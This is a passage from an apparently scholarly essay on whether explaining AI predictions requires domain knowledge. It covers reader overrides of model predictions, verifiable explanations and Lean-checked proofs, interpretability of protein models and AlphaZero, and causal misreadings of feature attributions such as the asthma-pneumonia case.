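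Readers can also doubt predictions that are sound. Chen and colleagues give "Chicago" as an example of a word that should not matter when judging whether a hotel review is fake, but later explain why it does matter in one well-known dataset. The fake reviews there are about Chicago hotels, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention specific details such as the street or neighbourhood. A reader who rejected predictions because they relied on "Chicago" would be using *H* exactly as the theory describes and could make the results worse, although a more patient reader might learn something about fake reviews.

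### When overruling the model pays

Suppose a model is right on 80 of 100 yes-or-no cases. A reader reverses the prediction in the 20 cases where the explanation looks wrong. Each reversal either corrects an error or makes a correct prediction wrong.

| How the reader chooses the 20 cases | Errors corrected | Correct predictions spoiled | Final number right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good judgement | 14 | 6 | 88 |
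| At random | 4 | 16 | 68 |
| Misleading beliefs | 2 | 18 | 64 |

If the reader reverses *k* cases and *e* of them are errors, the number right changes by

$$e-(k-e)=2e-k$$

This is positive only if *e*/*k* is greater than one half, meaning that more than half of the predictions the reader reverses must be wrong. A reader whose suspicions are better than chance can easily fail to meet this condition. If 8 of the 20 cases were errors, the reader would be finding errors at twice the rate of random choice, but the total would still fall to 76.

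The test gets harder as models improve. When the model is wrong on 20% of cases, the reader has to find errors at more than 2.5 times the rate of random choice. When the model is wrong on 5%, the reader has to find them at more than ten times that rate. It also gets harder when there are more than two possible answers, because the reader then has to supply the right one. If the reader does so for a share *a* of the errors, the condition becomes

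$$\frac{e}{k}>\frac{1}{1+a}$$

If *a* is one half, two thirds of the overruled predictions must be wrong. Even a rise from 80 to 88 correct predictions is not complementary performance if the reader would have got 90 right without the model.

### How well the premises hold

The premise that *g* holds no further information about its own errors is the most doubtful, because many models report a confidence with each prediction. Confidence is calibrated if, for example, predictions made with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. Suppose the model above reports 96% confidence for 50 of its predictions and 64% for the other 50. If it is calibrated, 2 of its errors are in the 96% group and 18 are in the 64% group. Anyone who sees the confidence figures, including the alien, can therefore tell where most of the errors are.

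This is a counterexample to part of Theorem 2 as Chen and colleagues word it, since the figures come from *g* alone and improve the reader's understanding of model error. But their more carefully stated premise, that *g* cannot improve on its own prediction, still holds. Even the doubtful predictions are right 64% of the time, so the alien has no reason to reverse any of them.

However, the alien could give the 50 doubtful cases to a colleague who reads English. If the colleague is right 70% of the time, whether the model is confident or doubtful, they will get 35 of those cases right. Added to the model's 48 correct answers on the other cases, that makes 83, more than the 80 the model gets alone or the 70 the colleague would. The person who decides whom to trust needs no domain knowledge, but somebody on the team does. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) describes the ideal as following the person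 or the AI, whichever is more confident. This requires both to be calibrated.

Combining human and model answers may improve accuracy little in practice. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) combined answers from GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, with answers from online participants on questions ranging from science to detecting deception. The model alone answered 68.9% of the questions correctly, and the best combination they found by comparing confidence answered 69.3% correctly. The model's confidence was distributed similarly for right and wrong answers. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, so even a perfect choice of whom to follow would have reached only about 78%. On the questions where the model was least confident, it still got 37.7% right, compared with 28.4% for unaided people.

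*Reliable AI Needs to Externalize Implicit Knowledge* (2026) notes that a model checking its own work cannot detect errors that it makes consistently. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026) found something similar in *Justified or Just Convincing?*. When they reworded the answers in which language models were least confident to sound unsure, raters judged the answers no better than when every answer was made to sound unsure. Most of the raters were themselves language models, which agreed only moderately with human raters in a small comparison.

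The premise of a fixed reader is also restrictive. Suppose the alien learns the right answer after each case and keeps a tally. After a few hundred cases, it might notice that the model is usually wrong when the explanation highlights a certain string, and start reversing those predictions without knowing what the string means. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026) studies this kind of learning and proves that people can more efficiently learn the best way to use an AI's predictions if the AI's confidence is perfectly aligned with their own.

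In an appendix, Chen and colleagues discuss readers who learn over time, but these readers learn from predictions and explanations, not from the right answers. Chen and colleagues could reply that the tally is itself a form of *H*. That seems fair, but it makes the theorem less impressive, since the necessary domain knowledge might then be only a column of numbers. Such a tally is also hard to keep in lending, where the right answer can take years to arrive and never arrives for applicants the bank refused.

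The premise that explanations come from *g* alone is the easiest to give up, and Chen and colleagues recommend doing so. They suggest telling readers, for instance, that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important feature. Suppose the 20 suspicious cases in the example above all have the same highlighted word, and the explanation includes a note that the model was right on only 30% of past cases with that word. The alien would reverse all 20 predictions and, if the pattern held, get 88 right. Somebody still had to establish the right answers to the past cases, so the domain knowledge now comes from the people who prepared the note instead of the reader. A loan officer who compares an applicant with past borrowers, and knows which of them repaid, gets the same kind of help.

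Zhu and colleagues tested a version of this idea by having a stronger language model check each factual claim in an answer's justification and mark those it rated doubtful. Raters then became better at telling right answers from wrong ones for all three models and both sets of factual questions tested. Their scores rose by between 0.026 and 0.086 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

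### The experiment with anonymous features

Chen and colleagues also ran an experiment, which they present as supporting evidence, not a direct test of the theorems. They recruited 242 US adults online and asked each of them to judge whether eight people earned more than $50,000 a year. For each person, participants saw an age, an education level, a prediction from an "AI", and an explanation that highlighted either age or education as the important factor. The researchers wrote the predictions and explanations themselves to control how well they matched common beliefs. Each profile was of someone aged 23 to 26 with a master's degree or someone aged 46 to 49 with only a middle-school education, so age and education always suggested opposite answers.

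Chen and colleagues replaced the labels "age" and "education" with "feature A" and "feature B" for 106 participants. This group agreed with the AI 70.64% of the time, compared with 54.32% for the 136 people who saw the real labels. The researchers conclude that people without intuitions about a task tend to rely on the AI.

The difference is large, but it does not show that the labels helped anyone catch errors, because the researchers measured agreement, not accuracy. Half of the predictions matched what education would suggest and half contradicted it, so someone who ignored the AI and went by education would have agreed with it exactly 50% of the time. The people who saw labels agreed 54.32% of the time, so they may simply have followed their own beliefs. According to the theory, people with no intuitions should have accepted every prediction, but the group without labels did not. Perhaps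 they assumed that a high value for either feature meant a high income, which would itself be an intuition about mechanism.

A finer comparison uses the 70 people in the labelled group who had said beforehand that income rises with both age and education, and that education matters more.

| The prediction matches | The explanation highlights | Agreement with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Education | Education | 90.71% |
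| Education | Age | 83.57% |
| Age | Age | 25.00% |
| Age | Education | 22.14% |

The top two rows show the effect of the explanation most clearly, because the predictions are the same and only the highlighted feature changes. An explanation that conflicted with people's beliefs lowered agreement by about 7 percentage points (*p* = 0.017). Chen and colleagues point out that the much bigger drop between the top and bottom halves of the table could have occurred even if everyone had ignored the explanations. Domain beliefs affected how people responded to explanations, but they had a far larger effect on responses to the predictions.

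### Verifying the answer instead of judging the reasoning

In a rival account, *In Search of Verifiability*, Fok and Weld (2023) argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify that the model's answer is correct. Most explanations instead describe how the model reached its answer.

Fok and Weld's main example is a maze for which an AI claims that there is a way through and draws the path. Finding a path may take a person a long time, but following one takes seconds, so the person can accept the good answers and work only on the mazes where the AI's path runs into a wall. They compare this to mathematical problems whose solutions are hard to find but quick to check, such as colouring a network with three colours so that no two linked points match. The check can confirm the AI's claim but not refute it, because a bad path does not prove that no good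 path exists. How much a path helps also depends on the question. If the AI has to say which of three exits is nearest, they expect that showing one path would not help much, but that showing the shortest path to each exit would.

The same kind of explanation can allow verification in one task but not in another. A highlighted sentence from a trusted source is enough to verify an answer about where Albert Einstein was born. But highlighted praise for a film's special effects doesn't show that a review is positive, since the reviewer may go on to call the film terrible.

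Fok and Weld list 29 results from earlier studies. In five, the explanations let people verify the AI's answer, and in all five the person and the AI together did better than either alone. Of the other 24 results, 21 showed no such benefit. The other three did, but the benefit also appeared when people saw only the AI's answers and confidence. The pattern is striking, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known.

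They agree with Chen and colleagues that readers need some knowledge of the task, because nobody can check a path through a maze without knowing that walls are impassable. But this is knowledge of what makes an answer correct, which can be much simpler than knowledge of which features should matter. They doubt that knowing which features should matter helps much in practice. A model can be wrong for a plausible reason, so the reader sees nothing suspicious. It can also be right for a bad reason, so the reader rejects a correct answer or, at best, has to solve the problem from scratch. In the example of 100 cases, even the reader with good judgement misses 6 errors and rejects 6 correct answers.

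If Fok and Weld are right, domain knowledge is necessary but often far from sufficient. A loan officer with twenty years of experience cannot verify that an applicant will default, because the applicant's file does not contain that information. An expert can still notice a fatal flaw, and Fok and Weld give the example of a model that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan but, according to its explanation, relied on a mark outside the lung. They accept that explanations of this kind have sometimes produced complementary performance, but think such obvious flaws are rare.

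Guo and colleagues object that an explanation can be useful without verifying anything. For example, telling people a model's overall accuracy does not verify any single answer, but it may persuade them to rely on their own knowledge when the model is weak. They also reanalysed an experiment on fake hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that LIME ranked as important raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points, and highlighting random words raised it by 7, although neither kind of highlighting could verify that a review was fake. Fok and Weld list the same experiment as a failure because people with explanations still did not outperform the model. Both conclusions can be correct, since Guo and colleagues compare people with and without explanations, while Fok and Weld compare people with the model.

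More recent work mostly supports the emphasis on checking. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) reports a study in which people checked AI-generated answers against a document. Retrieved passages and AI-written explanations both saved time, but the AI-written explanations made people rely more on the answers and catch fewer wrong ones. Explanations that people can check don't always help, though. In Zhu and colleagues' small comparison, 19 undergraduates judged whether answers to competition-level mathematics problems were right. They were correct 83.6% of the time when they saw only the answer and 80.9% when they also saw the reasoning. The students could apparently check the answers well enough without the reasoning.

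*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) proposes that domain experts should verify AI outputs and that everyone else should rely on the experts, as patients do with pharmacists. Most people would then not need domain knowledge, but this works only for outputs that experts can verify.

### Proofs that a computer can check

Formal proofs are the extreme case of verification. Lean is a programming language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. In their MIT lecture notes, *Lean*, Freer and Subramanian (2026) describe the language's design as a small trusted program, the kernel, that checks untrusted proofs. The check does not depend on where a proof came from, so people can use it on an AI's proofs as readily as on their own. *From Trust to Verification* (Simons Foundation, 2026) presents Lean as a remedy for a "trust bottleneck" in mathematics, where nobody can personally check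 every result.

On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about a function that encodes the prime numbers. Alpöge had worked on it with Anthropic's model Claude. As Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, explains, there was no paper, only Lean code, which ran to 17 million lines. The next day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the Lean and Mathlib communities certified that the proof was correct. (Mathlib is Lean's shared library of mathematics.) They had confirmed four things:

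| What they had to confirm | How they confirmed it | Does this take number theory? |
|---|---|---|
| The formal statement expresses the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted it | Yes |
| The code compiles | Dozens of people compiled it | No |
| The code proves that statement and not another | Two programs compared the statements | No |
| The proof is valid | Several independent programs checked it | No |

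Only one of these steps requires domain knowledge. Nobody had to understand the proof to decide whether to accept the result, because the checkers replaced that expertise. Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026) reported several days later that the proof still had no complete explanation for human readers. A mathematician will need one to learn why the hypothesis is true.

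*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (2026) argued that formal proofs by AI only move the problem. If a proof is short enough for people to inspect, they could have checked it informally, and if it is too long, they have to trust the AI that wrote it. The claim about long proofs is wrong. The people who certified the 17 million lines did not have to trust Claude, because they relied on separate programs, including some that third parties had written in different programming languages.

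The objection is stronger when applied to the formal statement, because no checker can compare it with what people meant. Suppose someone wants to prove that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, but types "odd numbers" instead of "primes". The resulting statement is trivial (10 is 1 + 9, for example), but the kernel would still accept a valid proof of it. The alien could run the kernel and correctly conclude that the proof was valid, but would need someone who knew mathematics to say what it proved.

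## Whether a model can be understood first and the domain learned from it

The alien in Chen and colleagues' example cannot use an explanation to correct a model, because it does not know the subject. Ayonrinde and Jaburi think that somebody almost as ignorant could still work out how a model operates, and then learn the subject from it. They distinguish Domain Theory, which is about the subject (for a protein model, the biology of proteins), from Model Theory, which is about neural networks, including how they represent the world and generalise to new cases. They argue that all interpretation requires Model Theory, but that interpreting a protein model takes "only minimal knowledge about proteins ahead of explanation". The aim is to learn biology from the model, possibly including biology that nobody knows yet. Adams, Bai and colleagues have a similar aim in *From Mechanistic Interpretability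 to Mechanistic Biology* (2025), where they use what they find inside a protein model to generate hypotheses about biological mechanisms.

This is compatible with Chen and colleagues' proof that explanations alone cannot reveal errors, because the proof concerns one case at a time and a reader who never learns, whereas Ayonrinde and Jaburi are interested in general patterns. Their definition of mechanistic interpretability also doesn't mention the domain. An explanation qualifies if it is model-level (about the network, not the product built around it), ontic (about things that really exist in the network), causal-mechanistic (a chain of causes without gaps) and falsifiable (able to be shown wrong).

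Learning biology from a network also requires the premise that a network that predicts new cases well contains structure that roughly matches the world. Ayonrinde and Jaburi defend this premise with the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science. Satellite navigation relies on the theory of relativity, and its accuracy would be a miracle if the theory were far from the truth. They argue that a network's success on new cases would likewise be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to the world.

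Accuracy alone would not support this conclusion. *One-way Explainability Isn't The Message* (Srinivasan, Bain and Coiera, 2022) describes a chess program that Kenneth Thompson presented in 1977. It played the endgame of king and queen against king and rook by looking up each position in an enormous table of all possible positions. International masters could not beat it, and when they asked about its strategy, the only answer was that the move was in the table. Ayonrinde and Jaburi can set this case aside because their premise is about models that generalise, and the table gives no move for a position it does not list.

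A harder problem is that the structure found in a model may describe something other than what the researcher wants to understand. Protein language models learn to fill in missing amino acids in protein sequences. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) cites evidence that these models mainly store patterns of amino acids that evolved together, rather than the physics of protein folding. The patterns are real and useful, but a researcher would be wrong to interpret them as the physics of folding.

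Researchers have to find a structure in the model, name it, and check it against the world. Whether minimal domain knowledge is enough depends on which of these they are doing.

### Finding a structure

Simon and Zou studied a small version of the protein language model ESM-2. Each of its six layers represents an amino acid with 320 numbers, and each number usually mixes several unrelated concepts. To separate them, Simon and Zou trained sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite the 320 numbers as a combination of a few items from a much longer list:

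$$\mathbf{x}\approx\mathbf{b}+\sum_{i} f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i$$

Here **x** is the 320 numbers, **b** is a constant, each **d**ᵢ is a fixed pattern called a feature, and *f*ᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. These features are inside the model, unlike the input features that SHAP scores. Each layer has 10,240 features, and only a few are active for any one amino acid. The training used sequences from 5 million proteins and no biological labels.

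The method still relies on assumptions, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge, namely that concepts add together and that few are active at once. But these are assumptions about neural networks, so someone who knew nothing about proteins could make them.

Simon and Zou used existing biological knowledge to choose between autoencoders. They trained 20 for each layer and kept the one whose features best matched Swiss-Prot, a database that records what the parts of proteins do. This was a sensible way to choose, but it favours autoencoders that recover known biology, which is a drawback if the goal is to discover something new.

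The scoring also took some biology. One feature responds to just two positions in a region called the tyrosine recombinase domain, which is hundreds of amino acids long. Its precision (the share of its responses that fall inside such a domain) is perfect, but its recall (the share of the domains' amino acids that it picks out) is only 0.011. The usual combined score is

$$F_1=\frac{2\times\text{precision}\times\text{recall}}{\text{precision}+\text{recall}}\approx 0.02$$

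which makes the feature look worthless. Simon and Zou instead counted a domain as found if the feature responded anywhere inside it. That raises the recall and the combined score to 1. Someone had to know that two positions can be enough to identify a whole domain.

With this scoring, up to 2,548 features in a layer matched at least one Swiss-Prot concept, and together they covered up to 143 concepts. By comparison, at most 46 of the original neurons in a layer matched a concept, and they covered at most 15 concepts. Simon and Zou then shuffled the model's weights and repeated the procedure. Hundreds of features still responded to particular amino acids, but none matched the biological concepts, so the matches depended on what ESM-2 had learned.

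A structure can be present in a model without affecting its predictions. *From conservation scores to language models* notes that in some protein models, up to 63% of the strongest attention links (connections the network makes between positions in a sequence) join amino acids that are close together in the folded protein, compared with 1.3% expected by chance. It adds that this does not prove the models rely on the folded shape. Simon and Zou tested whether some of their features affected predictions by directly changing features that respond when the amino acid glycine appears at every third position. Increasing these features at one glycine made the model more likely to predict another three positions later. They picked this example because the result is easy to measure, and more complex biological concepts would be harder to test this way.

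AlphaZero, which learned chess by playing against itself, outperforms every human expert. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be recovered from its network, although it was not trained on human games. This is good evidence that successful models contain real structure. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts people did not already have. They compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred in a position with inferior lines it had considered, and searched for a simple pattern in the network's activity that was consistently stronger along the preferred line.

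Two filters then removed most of the candidates, and neither required a chess player's judgement. To test whether a concept was teachable, Schut and colleagues took an early version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the final version's move in positions involving the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. To test whether a concept was new, they checked whether patterns from AlphaZero's games could reproduce it more accurately than patterns from grandmasters' games. This removed 27.1% of the rest, leaving fewer than 2 in 100 of the original candidates. The novelty filter did use human chess knowledge, but in the form of game records, which someone who cannot play chess could collect.

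So far the evidence mostly favours Ayonrinde and Jaburi. But domain knowledge may also be necessary to build a model worth studying, because people cannot learn chemistry from a model that has not learned it. Srinvasan and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers gave neural networks about 100 human-selected definitions of chemical groups and rings. Across 73 datasets about the activity of molecules, one type of network improved on 71 and another on 63.

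### Naming it

Fewer than 20% of the features in ESM-2 matched a Swiss-Prot concept, and a matching label could still mislead. Simon and Zou describe three features that all received the label for a barrel-shaped structure in one family of bacterial proteins. Only one, which scored 0.998, was specific to that family. The other two, which scored 0.793 and 0.611, also responded to similar barrels in other proteins, so "barrel" would have been a better label. To see this, someone had to look at the proteins and recognise the shape, which is easy for a structural biologist but probably not for a specialist in neural networks.

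Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that existing words are inadequate even when experts use them. They assume that people and machines divide up the world differently, even where they seem to agree. For example, in 2017 OpenAI researchers found a neuron whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and called it a "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues would give the machine's concept a new name, such as "sentiment" with a subscript M, as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has examined. If they are right, domain knowledge can mislead an expert into seeing a familiar idea in an unfamiliar pattern.

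They also show that new words can be useful in practice. They taught a language model several new words by training only the numbers that represent each word. One word stood for answers the model rated highly, and using it in prompts helped show what kinds of answers those were.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that people may be able to describe any new concept in ordinary words, but they argue that the descriptions would often be long and awkward, as if people had to describe a house every time they mentioned one. This concession makes their conclusion weaker than their title. If such descriptions are possible, existing words could express machine concepts, and new words would only make those concepts easier to discuss. Hewitt and colleagues also say that being able to refer to a concept is not the same as understanding it.

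Biologists do have a shortage of names. *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model* notes that a major database of short protein motifs contained only about 350 in 2025. Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider a worse possibility, that models contain "alien concepts" that no explanation could make understandable to people. They conjecture that few or none of these concepts are important to how models behave, but they give no argument for this and accept that interpretability research may fail if they are wrong. They also accept that the best explanation depends on the concepts its reader already has. This seems hard to reconcile with their claim about minimal domain knowledge, at least when the goal is a name that biologists can use.

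Schut and colleagues gave four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, puzzles based on 13 of AlphaZero's concepts. The players tried the puzzles, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept.

| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
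| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

The players improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2. Schut and colleagues present these results as a proof of concept, because four players is a very small sample. They also note that the puzzles may have differed in difficulty, and that the players may simply have learned to look for stranger moves.

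The study suggests that people can learn from a model's internal representations, but its participants already knew a great deal about chess. In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it to a different square, which provoked a pawn move by Black, and then retreated it to the square the grandmaster had chosen. The pawn move weakened Black's king enough for White to give up the queen later for a knight and a bishop, normally a bad trade. A beginner who saw this solution would notice only that the bishop had taken two moves to reach a square it could have reached in one. Schut and colleagues chose such strong players because they were more likely to understand the new ideas.

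Understanding a name may not be enough either. Readers know the word "Chicago", but few would see why it marks fake hotel reviews until someone reminded them that people who invent a stay tend to leave out local details. Chen and colleagues call this expanding human intuitions, because readers can apply it to later reviews. The explanation highlighted the word, but the reason came from people who knew how the dataset was made and how people write fiction.

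### Checking it against the world

The proposed reason for "Chicago" could be wrong. If it is right, "Boston" should be a sign of fake reviews in a similar collection about Boston hotels. Studying the original model further would not settle this, because it learned only from reviews of Chicago hotels.

In *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022), the philosopher Emily Sullivan argues that "link uncertainty", a lack of independent evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, usually limits what people can learn about the world from the model much more than its complexity does. For example, a model that recognises skin cancer in photographs can add to people's understanding even if they do not know how it works, because doctors have plenty of evidence that a lesion's appearance is related to disease. A model that predicts sexual orientation from photographs of faces cannot, because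 there is little evidence that facial appearance is related to sexual orientation.

If Sullivan is right, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's method cannot produce knowledge of proteins without evidence from outside the model. Such evidence can be easy to get. One of Simon and Zou's features responds to a motif called the Nudix box. It responded strongly to a protein that had no such label in Swiss-Prot, but Simon and Zou found a reference to the motif in the protein's entry in another database, InterPro. The feature had therefore exposed a gap in Swiss-Prot, not in what biologists knew. Another feature suggested where certain bacterial enzymes bind other molecules, in proteins with no recorded binding sites. Simon and Zou say these suggestions need further work to validate.

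*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* compares features with data from deep mutational scanning, in which researchers make many mutated versions of a protein and measure how well each one works. The more positions at which a mutation suppressed a feature, the more function the protein had lost in the laboratory, even though the method had not used these measurements. This is strong evidence that the features are related to how proteins work. But the features had already been matched to known biology, so the comparison does not show that someone can discover a new biological concept inside a model and confirm it in the laboratory.

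*Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looks for new knowledge in a model that predicts how much heat nanobodies, which are small antibody fragments, can withstand. Some of the model's features pointed to amino acids already known to stabilise nanobodies. Others pointed to amino acids that nobody had characterised, which are still only candidate stabilisers. Interpreting the features also relied heavily on manual analysis by experts, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that minimal domain knowledge is enough.

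Ayonrinde and Jaburi, citing the philosophers Räz and Beisbart, make a good reply to Sullivan. A scientist who wants to explain a phenomenon, and not just predict it, has to know the reasons behind the model's predictions. Doctors may be sure that a skin-cancer model responds to real signs of disease and still not know which signs. Studying the inside of a model can also reduce link uncertainty by turning the general claim that the model is accurate into more specific claims that a laboratory can test, as the comparison with mutated proteins shows. These are reasons to look inside models, but outside evidence is still needed.

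This need is much smaller in chess. Schut and colleagues marked the grandmasters' answers against AlphaZero's own moves, which was reasonable because the rules of chess are fully known and AlphaZero plays better than any person. Researchers can't treat a protein model as the final authority on proteins in the same way.

### Whether the knowledge must be a person's

A researcher who lacks domain knowledge could get some of it from a language model. Simon and Zou tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model much weaker than current ones. For each of 1,200 randomly chosen features, they gave Claude information about a set of proteins and how strongly the feature responded to each. Claude wrote a description of the feature, then used it to predict the responses to a different set of proteins. The median correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.72, so for a typical feature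 the predictions accounted for about half of the variation. The quality of a description was only weakly related to whether the feature matched a Swiss-Prot concept. A researcher who knows very little biology can therefore get a useful description of many features, including some that the standard labels do not cover.

Most of the domain knowledge still came from people. The information Claude received about each protein came from Swiss-Prot and included written notes as well as labels. Claude's predictions were less accurate for one feature that responded to a type of helix that Swiss-Prot does not annotate and that occurs in proteins with very different functions.

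The correlation also does not show whether a description correctly explains why a feature responds. If a feature detects a small motif that occurs mainly in one family of enzymes, a description that mentions only the family might predict its responses quite well. A biologist who relied on that description could miss the motif, which might be the more interesting discovery.

Another risk is that a language model can fill gaps in an explanation with its general knowledge of the domain. The refusal letter that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from SHAP values suggested asking for a smaller loan, which was probably an addition of this kind. A reader who knows little about lending or SHAP would have trouble telling which sentences describe the model and which come from Claude's general knowledge. Testing a description on new cases, as Simon and Zou did, catches some of these additions, because a description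 that is true of proteins in general but not of the feature will predict the feature's responses poorly.

Stronger language models will probably take over more of the naming, and they can also suggest experiments. But to confirm that an amino acid stabilises a nanobody, a person or a robot has to make the nanobody and heat it, whereas a program can do all the checking of a Lean proof once people agree on the statement to be proved.

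## Reading a learned association as a cause

Most readers of a model explanation cannot run experiments to test what it suggests. Their most common mistake is to take "the model uses this feature" to mean "this feature causes the outcome". Sarpong and Commey list three versions of this mistake from published papers: that a feature caused a prediction, that raising the feature by one unit would change the prediction by the amount of its attribution, and that the feature matters more than another for the phenomenon itself. They argue that no standard attribution method supports any of these claims without strong extra assumptions.

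### Asthma and pneumonia

The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project that trained models to predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that high-risk patients could be admitted to hospital and low-risk patients treated as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. But a simpler system, which produced readable rules from the same kind of data, had learned that a history of asthma lowers a pneumonia patient's risk of death.

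Caruana (2017), in *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, recalls asking the project's doctors about this rule. They considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. Hospitals usually admitted pneumonia patients with asthma at once, often straight to intensive care. These patients probably also noticed breathing trouble earlier and sought help sooner. Fast, aggressive treatment had lowered their death rate below that of other patients.

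The team decided not to use the neural networks on patients. They knew of ways to correct the asthma pattern, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they could not see what else the networks had learned. If pregnant women also received unusually aggressive care, for example, a network might recommend sending them home. The team chose logistic regression, a weighted sum that was less accurate but readable. It had learned the same asthma pattern, but they could change the asthma weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

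Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues used the records of pneumonia patients from that project to train a newer kind of readable model, which adds up one curve for each feature and a few terms for pairs of features. The asthma pattern appeared again, along with two that nobody had noticed in the 1990s: lower predicted risks for patients with chronic lung disease and for those with a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that early and aggressive care explains these patterns too, but they recommend investigating before anyone edits the model.

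The curves are the model, so they are a perfectly faithful explanation of it. Caruana and colleagues still warn against reading them causally, because adding or removing a correlated feature and retraining the model would change some of the curves.

### What happens if the hospital acts on the attribution

Some invented numbers show how a correct attribution can lead to a deadly decision. Suppose that, without intensive care, pneumonia kills 20% of patients with asthma and 10% of patients without it. Hospitals send every asthma patient to intensive care, which cuts that group's risk to 5%. A tenth of all patients have asthma. A model with asthma as its only feature will predict 5% for patients who have it and 10% for everyone else, so its average prediction is

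$$0.1\times 5\%+0.9\times 10\%=9.5\%$$

Asthma therefore gets an attribution of 5 − 9.5 = −4.5 percentage points. Suppose a hospital takes this to mean that asthma patients are safe and sends them home.

| Care for asthma patients | Their risk of death | Average risk | Attribution after training on these records | Deaths per 1,000 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 5% | 9.5% | −4.5 points | 95 |
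| Sent home | 20% | 11% | +9 points | 110 |

The decision causes 15 more deaths per 1,000 people. A model trained on the new records would give asthma a large positive attribution, although the disease had not changed. Neither attribution equals the 10 points that asthma adds to the risk when nobody gets intensive care.

A reader could foresee the danger only by knowing that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, that hospitals treated these patients differently, and that the treatment worked very well. The reader also had to know that the hospital planned to use the predictions to decide who would get that treatment. The explanation contains none of these facts. The planned use matters as much as the medical facts because, as Caruana points out, the same model could serve an insurer well. An insurer that wants to know how many patients will survive under current care should use the 5% figure.

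Caruana also remarks that nobody needs a medical background to question the asthma rule. That seems right, but a lay reader might then explain it wrongly, deciding that the records were faulty or that asthma medicines protect the lungs. Even a doctor who knew that asthma was dangerous, but not how hospitals admitted these patients, might correct the weight for asthma and have no reason to suspect the one for chest pain.

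Readers also need to know how the data were recorded. The newer model predicts a lower risk for patients whose blood urea nitrogen, a measure related to kidney function, is recorded as zero, although healthy levels are between 10 and 20. A zero in these records means that staff did not measure the level or assumed it was normal. Caruana and colleagues infer that doctors tend not to order the test for patients who look healthy. The zero is therefore evidence of a doctor's impression, and a reader who mistook it for a laboratory result would draw a false conclusion about kidney function.

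### Choosing what counts as normal

The attribution of −4.5 points also depends on the comparison group. If the method compared the patient with visitors to a chest clinic, half of whom had asthma, the average prediction would be 7.5% and the attribution −2.5 points. No comparison group could make the attribution positive, because the model never predicts a risk below 5%. A more suitable group can make an attribution more relevant, but it cannot correct the mistaken belief that asthma is protective.

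Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, connect the choice of comparison group to a psychological theory that people explain an event by contrasting it with what would have been normal in the circumstances. They trained a model to predict bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., and compared October 10 and December 3, 2012. Both days were about 13°C, and the model predicted 6,117 rentals for the first and 6,241 for the second. The usual Shapley values, which fill in unknown features from all the days in the data, gave nearly the same explanation for both days. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. Someone who knows the local climate would expect the explanations to differ, and would notice that the method had used the whole year as its baseline.

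### Correlated features and impossible people

Filling in unknown features from the whole dataset can also produce people who could not exist. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (Frye, Rowat and Feige, 2019) gives an example from census data, in which the method could combine the marital status "never married" with the family relationship "husband". The model was not trained on such people, so its predictions for them may be meaningless, but those predictions still count towards the attribution. Anyone who understands the column names can see this problem, but it might take a specialist to recognise that two laboratory results cannot occur together.

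Filling in values from similar cases avoids most impossible combinations but can give credit to a feature that the model ignores. Suppose a model of bicycle rentals uses only the temperature and predicts 100 fewer rentals for each degree below the yearly average. Winter days are 10 degrees below that average, but today is a mild winter day, only 4 degrees below. The model therefore predicts 400 fewer rentals than average. Three versions of the Shapley value divide up the 400 differently:

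| Method | Season | Temperature |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in from all days | 0 | −400 |
| Fill in from similar days | −500 | +100 |
| Reveal the season first | −1,000 | +600 |

The first row correctly shows that the season is not in the model's formula. In the third row, learning that it is winter lowers the expected temperature by 10 degrees and so lowers the prediction by 1,000. Learning that the day is mild then raises it by 600. The second row averages this order with the opposite one, in which the temperature accounts for the entire net drop of 400.

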